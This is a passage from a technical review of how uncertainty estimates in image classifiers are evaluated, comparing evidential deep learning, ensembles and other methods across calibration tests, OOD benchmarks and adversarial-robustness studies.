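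Hofman and colleagues treat the annotators as part of the process that generates the data, so careless clicks count as randomness in the outcome. That is reasonable if the classifier's job is to predict what annotators will choose, but less so if its job is to identify the animal. Datasets of this kind are also scarce and cover familiar images, so they can't be used to check whether a score is right for an unfamiliar one, such as a teapot.

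### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) describes a test for two-class problems that needs only one label per item. The test groups together all inputs that get the same second-order distribution. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of inputs in class 1 equals the mean of that distribution.

Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the mean alone, so it can miss errors that epistemic calibration detects. Suppose a model gives class 1 a mean probability of 0.8 for many inputs. Half of these inputs have narrow distributions, and 95% of them belong to class 1. The other half have wide distributions, and 65% of them belong to class 1. The average is 80%, so the model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense on these inputs. Epistemic calibration fails because the model is too confident on the inputs with wide distributions.

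Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Let r be the share of class 1 in a group and m the mean of the group's distribution. The average squared distance between r and a probability drawn from the distribution should equal the variance of the distribution, and the error is the difference between the two. But the average squared distance from r is always

(r − m)² + variance

so the variance cancels, and the error is (r − m)². In the example it is 0.0225 in both groups. The test therefore doesn't check whether the spread has the right size. A model that gives every fair coin the Dirichlet (2, 2) passes, and so does one that gives every fair coin (200, 200), although their vacuities are 0.5 and 0.005. What the test does check is whether the spread contains information about the label that the mean has missed.

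For an evidential classifier at its optimum, α_0 is the same for every input, so two inputs with the same mean have the same Dirichlet, and epistemic calibration is identical to ordinary calibration. A large λ would still increase the calibration error, because it pulls the mean towards one half. With two classes and a perfectly clear image, the error is 0.111 for λ = 1 and 0.0001 for λ = 0.01.

To estimate the error, Hoarau clusters the inputs by the predictions of all ensemble members and averages the difference over the clusters. Small clusters add noise. On artificial data, the best estimates came from 10,000 test points and about 200 clusters, or about 50 points per cluster. At that size, if the true share is one half, random error in r adds about 0.005 to the estimate even for a perfect model. Evidential classifiers would be easier to test because a Dirichlet over two classes takes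 only two numbers to describe, while an ensemble of ten members takes ten.

Hoarau's experiments didn't include a network with Dirichlet outputs. On CIFAR-10, with each class tested in turn against the other nine, the errors were about 0.01 or less for dropout, deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, and about 0.04 for random forests. Most models were 90% to 93% accurate, hardly better than the 90% from always answering "no". A model that predicts 0.1 for every image, with any spread, would have an error of zero on this task, so low errors here are weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

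### A single score for accuracy and precision

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, convert every method's output to a credal set and give it one number:

E = d + T · N

Here d is the distance between the true label and the closest corner of the credal set, N measures how imprecise the set is, and T is a user-chosen trade-off parameter. Lower values of E are better. The paper writes T as λ, but this λ is unrelated to the regularisation weight.

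The conversion starts from several probability vectors for one input, which come from the ensemble members or from random draws from the Dirichlet. For each subset A of the classes, the lower probability is the smallest total that any of the vectors gives to A. A standard formula, the Möbius inverse, turns the lower probabilities into masses m(A), which express support for a set of classes without dividing it among them. The imprecision is then

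N = Σ_A m(A) ln |A|

where |A| is the number of classes in A. It is 0 for a single probability vector and ln K for total ignorance. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, d is −ln of the highest probability that the set allows for the right class.

Manchingal and colleagues intend T to reflect the application. When a system can pass difficult cases to a person, as in sorting drone photographs of diseased crops, they suggest a low T, which tolerates imprecise sets. When it must act at once, as in a self-driving car, they suggest a high one. The ranking depends heavily on this choice. These are their averages for CIFAR-10, with E worked out for three values of T:

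| Model | Accuracy | d | N | E, T = 0.01 | E, T = 0.1 | E, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 59.1% | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.025 | 0.229 | 2.270 |
| Deep ensemble, as a set | 93.8% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.415 |
| Deep ensemble, averaged | 93.8% | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |

Below T ≈ 0.015, the evidential classifier ranks best, although it misclassifies 41% of the images. Its credal sets are so large that they nearly always include a vector that gives the right class a probability close to 1. Above T ≈ 0.43, replacing the ensemble's predictions with their average improves its value. This is awkward for a framework meant to evaluate uncertainty-aware predictions without reducing them to single vectors.

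A more basic objection is that N depends on the number of draws. The density of a Dirichlet with parameters of at least 1 is positive everywhere inside the simplex, so with enough draws the lower probability of every proper subset approaches 0 and N approaches ln K, whatever the evidence. With two classes, N is ln 2 times the range of the drawn probabilities. For the Dirichlet (50, 50), N averages about 0.12 with 15 draws and about 0.17 with 100. Manchingal and colleagues used 100 draws for the evidential classifier and 15 networks for the ensemble, so part of the difference in N comes from the different sample sizes.

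The evidential distance of 0.002 is also hard to explain by sampling alone. Among 100 draws from a flat Dirichlet, the highest probability for the right class would typically be about 0.42, a distance of 0.86. The credal sets therefore seem to extend well beyond the draws, possibly because the method approximates by setting negative masses to zero and, when there are many classes, using only some of the subsets.

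Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the mapping to credal sets, on the two measures and on adding them linearly, and they repeated the analysis with other distance and imprecision measures. The framework ranks set-valued and ordinary predictions together, which few alternatives can do. A fair comparison with it would give every method the same number of draws, include the averaged predictions and report the whole range of T instead of one value.

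### Confounds

Even a valid comparison can give the wrong answer if the models differ in something other than their treatment of uncertainty. The main confounds are these:

| Confound | How it misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | A better classifier looks like a better uncertainty method | Report accuracy, and run active learning with random choices too |
| Backbone and starting weights | OOD detection depends strongly on the learned features | Use the same architecture and pretraining for every method |
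| Choice of measure | The order of two methods can depend on the formula | Add one measure that all the methods share |
| Regularisation weight λ | It changes the size of the scores and often the AUROC | Report it, and don't tune it on the OOD test sets |
| OOD data in training | The model has seen inputs like those in the test | Give outliers to every method or to none |
| Number of members or runs | It changes the bias, the range and the cost | Match it, or report the training cost |

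The choice of measure can reverse the order of two methods. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, dropout with mutual information had a higher AUROC on house numbers than the deep ensemble with the zero-one measure, 0.898 against 0.877. When both methods use the same measure, the ensemble has the higher AUROC. Selective prediction is less sensitive to the measure, but the order can still change. On ImageNet, dropout beat SubEnsemble when both used entropy and lost to it when both used the zero-one measure.

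Trying several values of λ on the test sets and reporting the best one can raise the AUROC, but it uses the OOD test data for training decisions. Tuning λ on a separate OOD dataset avoids this, as long as that dataset doesn't resemble the test sets too closely.

Training time can matter as much as the number of ensemble members. Hofman and colleagues needed about half an hour to train a single CIFAR-10 network and about five hours to train an ensemble. An evidential classifier that performs nearly as well as an ensemble may be the better choice, but readers can judge that only if a paper reports both training times.

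### A checklist for reporting

- The exact formula for every score, with its logarithm base and the number of classes K
- For evidential models, the activation function, the prior weight, λ with its schedule, and the data used to choose them
- The number of ensemble members, dropout runs or draws, and the training and prediction cost
- The accuracy of every model, next to its uncertainty results
- Results with each method's own measure and with one shared measure
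- Any OOD data used in training or tuning, and how it differs from the test data
- For thresholds, the percentile and the number of validation images
- The mean and standard deviation over several training runs
- The task that the result is about, such as "detects house numbers better", in place of "has better epistemic uncertainty"

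## How do evidential classifiers rank when the comparison is valid?

The standard evidential classifier detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ordinary softmax network on small images, but does worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Ensembles beat it on both. The first experiments, in 2018, had suggested it would do much better.

### The early claims

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet on handwritten digits and tested it on notMNIST, which contains images of letters. They compared their evidential version with a plain softmax network, dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, scoring each by the entropy of its mean prediction. The evidential network gave the letters entropies closest to the maximum of ln 10. It also did best when they trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested on the other five.

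This comparison used one shared measure, but Sensoy and colleagues plotted only the entropies of the unfamiliar images, so a network that returned the uniform vector for every input would have had the best curve. Evidential training raises the entropy of familiar images too, because every wrong class keeps a concentration of at least 1. An AUROC would have accounted for this by comparing the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar images.

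They also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. They generated these with the Fast Gradient Sign method, which changes all the pixels in one step, each in the direction that increases the loss. On digits, dropout kept the highest accuracy but made its mistakes with very high confidence, whereas the evidential network's mistakes had high entropy. They left the deep ensemble out of this test because it had already been trained on adversarial examples.

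### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, comparing nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained for another 50 epochs. They tuned each method's settings and ran the best ones five times. For methods with a second-order distribution, they tried up to fourteen scores, including vacuity and mutual information, and kept the one that worked best on each task. This meant no method could lose because of a badly chosen score, but methods with more scores had more chances to do well.

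They mainly asked whether any method produces an aleatoric score and an epistemic score that measure different things, and found that none did. They computed the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order. It was at least 0.78 on ImageNet for all twelve methods with a second-order distribution, and at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable, since ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images to learn from, but they estimated the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less. The correlation was only 0.15 between two scores from different sources, the entropy of a softmax network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from each class's average.

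The two scores had a correlation of 0.9993 for the evidential network on CIFAR-10. We would expect this when nearly all the evidence goes to one class, because both scores then fall steadily as that evidence grows.

Mucsányi and colleagues also trained on parts of CIFAR-10 and averaged the scores over the test images:

| Share of training data | Evidential, expected entropy | Evidential, mutual information | Ensemble, expected entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
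|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.701 | 0.296 | 0.235 | 0.161 |
| 50% | 0.869 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.716 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.037 |

Here the evidential epistemic score falls as the training data grow, whereas Shen and colleagues found it almost constant for the evidential models they trained. This is probably because the penalty used by Sensoy and colleagues pushes evidence towards zero for images that the network can't classify, so the average score drops as accuracy improves. Expected entropy also dropped by 58%, although the test images were no less ambiguous. The ensemble's expected entropy dropped by 64%, so this defect isn't specific to evidential learning.

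The evidential methods were clearly best at one ImageNet task, predicting which of their own classifications were wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues measured this by AUROC and noted that evidential learning and Posterior Network were less accurate than the other methods. The advantage disappeared when they required similar accuracies. It also disappeared when they measured the accuracy that remains after a classifier declines its most uncertain inputs, where most methods were within 0.03 of each other. The settings probably contributed to the advantage, because the search for them maximised this same AUROC on validation data and could favour settings that made errors easy to spot at the expense of accuracy.

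Evidential prediction is fast. A batch of ImageNet images took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.06 for the plain network, 0.48 for an ensemble of five and 2.1 for dropout.

### The November 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues covers 23 methods and a plain softmax network. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs on ImageNet, trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and ran everything three times. For OOD detection, they used the epistemic score from each method's original paper, such as vacuity for evidential learning. For selective prediction, they used total uncertainty where a method defines it.

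"Near" OOD images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do. For ImageNet, the near sets contain objects from similar but absent classes, and the far sets contain textures and photographs of plant and animal species. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The OOD columns below are AUROCs, and the selective columns are areas under the accuracy–rejection curve.

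| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.994 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.907 | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.987 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.989 |
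| Natural Posterior Network | – | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 | 0.888 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.990 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.995 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.997 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.997 |

Evidential learning loses to an ensemble that takes about eight times as long to train (25 hours against 3 on ImageNet), but it also loses to the plain softmax network, which takes about as long to train as evidential learning. On far OOD images for ImageNet, evidential learning ranks 19th of 24 entries and Posterior Network ranks last, only a little above chance. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits of a trained softmax network by a constant, scores 0.06 higher than evidential learning.

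On ImageNet, the evidential classifier trails by 0.036 on far images. This gap is unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviations over three runs are at most 0.005. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 0.022, the same as the evidential method's standard deviation, so the two methods are practically tied. Evidential learning is also level with dropout on the far images and ahead of it on the near ones.

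The selective prediction results are harder to interpret because the benchmark doesn't list accuracies alongside them. An area of 0.907 could come from a slightly less accurate classifier with good uncertainty scores or an equally accurate one with poor scores. The 2024 results on ImageNet suggest that lower accuracy is the explanation.

In active learning, evidential training seems to have failed. On a tabular dataset of capital letters, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds, the plain network averaged 93.4% accuracy with randomly chosen examples, while the evidential network averaged 17.7% with examples it selected. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 79.4% and 62.2%. The first 1,000 labels were random for every method, so poor selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The evidential network may have been stuck in the zero-evidence region that Pandey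 and Yu described. However, HetNet, which is not an evidential method, averaged only 15.7% on the letters, so the problem may lie in how these methods were adapted to small networks. Posterior Network reached 88.0% on the letters and 79.5% on CIFAR-10.

### An AUROC of 0.220

Natural Posterior Network, a 2022 successor to Posterior Network by several of the same researchers, has an AUROC of 0.220 on the far images for CIFAR-10. This is so far below 0.5 that the score must carry information, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 0.780 for far images and 0.744 for near ones. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.020 and 0.010, so one bad run can't be the cause.

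Either the code has the sign of the score wrong, or the network assigns more evidence to unfamiliar images, which would happen if its encoder placed them in denser parts of the feature space than ordinary test images. Comparing the average α_0 of the two groups would distinguish these cases. If it is larger for ordinary images, the sign is wrong.

The selective prediction result doesn't help to decide, because an area of 0.888 is compatible with any accuracy from 57%, if the classifier declines all its errors first, to 98%, if it declines them last. If the score ranked the images at random, the accuracy would be 88.8%.

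Until someone finds the cause, the 0.220 is weak evidence about evidential learning in general. Reporting 0.780 instead would be no better, because it would mean choosing the sign after seeing the OOD test data. It would also still be well below the plain network's 0.912.

### What changes together with the method

The benchmark compares complete packages, each with its own loss, score and settings, so a low AUROC doesn't show which part is at fault.

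The ranking depends partly on the score, and Hofman and colleagues also measured this effect on ImageNet. On the far images, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.820 with mutual information, 0.791 with a score based on squared error and 0.758 with the zero-one measure. With the zero-one measure, the ensemble falls below the plain network and is only 0.015 ahead of evidential learning. They compared scores only for methods that produce a sample of predictions, so the Dirichlet methods were not included. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with Re-EDL, the standard evidential method had practically the same AUROC with all four scores, which suggests that another score would not help it. That may not hold for ImageNet, where the penalty on wrong evidence is much weaker.

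The loss is a more likely cause. The benchmark trains evidential networks with squared error, the loss that did so badly in Pandey and Yu's test on CIFAR-100, and ImageNet has ten times as many classes. Starting from a pretrained network probably reduces the problem, but if some of it remained, we would expect the weaker selective prediction result.

The penalty weight also differs between studies. Mucsányi and colleagues found that a weight of 1 stopped the network from learning on ImageNet and settled on 0.001, while Hofman and colleagues used 0.01. Both used 1 on CIFAR-10. Posterior Network has a different difficulty on ImageNet, where it must fit a thousand density models, each to about 1,300 images that the encoder has reduced to 16 numbers. If this reduction discards the details that distinguish unfamiliar images, that could explain why Posterior Network performs near chance on ImageNet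 but respectably on CIFAR-10.

Hofman and colleagues present the poor OOD results as further evidence for the theoretical criticism of evidential learning. The results give it only weak support, because the criticism is mainly about the size of the score, which doesn't affect AUROC. Belief Matching has the same flaw and still ranked images well, so the benchmark's low rankings need another explanation.

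### Why newer variants report better results

Researchers who propose new variants usually report large gains. For example, Re-EDL and Yoon and Kim's flexible version separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 much better than the standard method. The benchmark results include neither of these variants, nor Belief Matching or bootstrap distillation, so they don't contradict the reported gains. But differences between the studies may make the gains look larger than they are in practice.

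Both gains are measured against the standard evidential method, which is no better than a plain softmax network. In the benchmark, the plain network averaged an AUROC of 0.912 over four far OOD sets for CIFAR-10, and the deep ensemble reached 0.948 on house numbers. Re-EDL's 0.922 on house numbers comes from a different network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement is catching up with the plain network.

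About two thirds of Re-EDL's improvement on house numbers also appears when the score is the highest predicted probability, which does not require a Dirichlet. The remaining third depends on scores such as vacuity or mutual information.

Tuning has a similar effect. Researchers normally tune their own method carefully, while Hofman and colleagues generally took the settings from each method's original paper. This could especially hurt evidential learning, because Shen and colleagues got their best AUROCs for a related loss with very small penalties, and the benchmark uses a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-10.

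Finally, most of the gains come from CIFAR-10, and results there are a poor guide to larger problems. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of method and score on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the two datasets was only 0.37 for OOD detection. It was below 0.5 for nine of their thirteen metrics. The kind of OOD image also matters. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty was the worst method in their ImageNet test, with an AUROC of 0.675, where the OOD images were ordinary images corrupted by blur, noise or other distortions. The same method beat the plain network in the 2026 benchmark, where the far-OOD images show unfamiliar things.

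### Corrupted and adversarial inputs

Mucsányi and colleagues applied natural corruptions to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. At the highest level, accuracy fell below 25%, but the uncertainty scores of nearly all methods, including the evidential ones, remained almost as good at identifying wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, the scores became worse at this as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the wider variety of images in ImageNet may explain the difference.

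Adversarial changes are a harder test because someone chooses them to cause errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four Dirichlet models: the standard evidential network, Posterior Network, a Prior Network and a network trained to imitate an ensemble. They mostly used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps instead of the single step of the Fast Gradient Sign method. Each attack searched for an altered image that would change the predicted class and stay within a given distance (the radius) of the original.

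They first asked whether differential entropy still separates correct predictions from wrong ones. These are the areas under the precision–recall curve for CIFAR-10:

| Model | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential | 97.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Posterior Network | 98.7 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Prior Network | 92.9 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble imitation | 97.6 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 |

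Much of this drop comes from lower accuracy rather than a worse uncertainty score. Kopetzki and colleagues describe wrong predictions as the positive class, but their numbers make sense only if correct predictions are. If wrong predictions were the positive class, the area would be close to 100, not 0, when an attack makes almost every prediction wrong. With correct predictions as the positive class, a random score has an area equal to the accuracy, so an attack that cut accuracy from 90% to 5% would cut that area from 90 to 5. The Prior Network's slower decline is consistent with this, since it also kept somewhat higher accuracy under attack, which the researchers attribute to its training on outliers.

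The second test, of whether differential entropy could tell attacked images from the originals, is better evidence against the scores. No model's detection rate rose enough to make up for the lost accuracy, and even large changes were hard to detect. In one example, the network correctly classified a picture of a frog but classified altered versions as a deer or a bird. A detector based on the total concentration α_0 would have missed these errors, because α_0 was at least as high for the altered versions as for the original.

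Posterior Network and the ensemble imitation detected one-step attacks better than many-step ones. This may explain why Sensoy and colleagues' results looked so encouraging, since they used only one-step attacks.

These attacks did not target the uncertainty score, but Kopetzki and colleagues also designed some that do, by searching for small input changes that raise or lower it. These attacks could make the models confident about OOD inputs and uncertain about ordinary ones. Anyone who knows a system's weights and can alter its inputs could use them to get an unfamiliar input past an uncertainty threshold, or to send human reviewers large numbers of ordinary ones.
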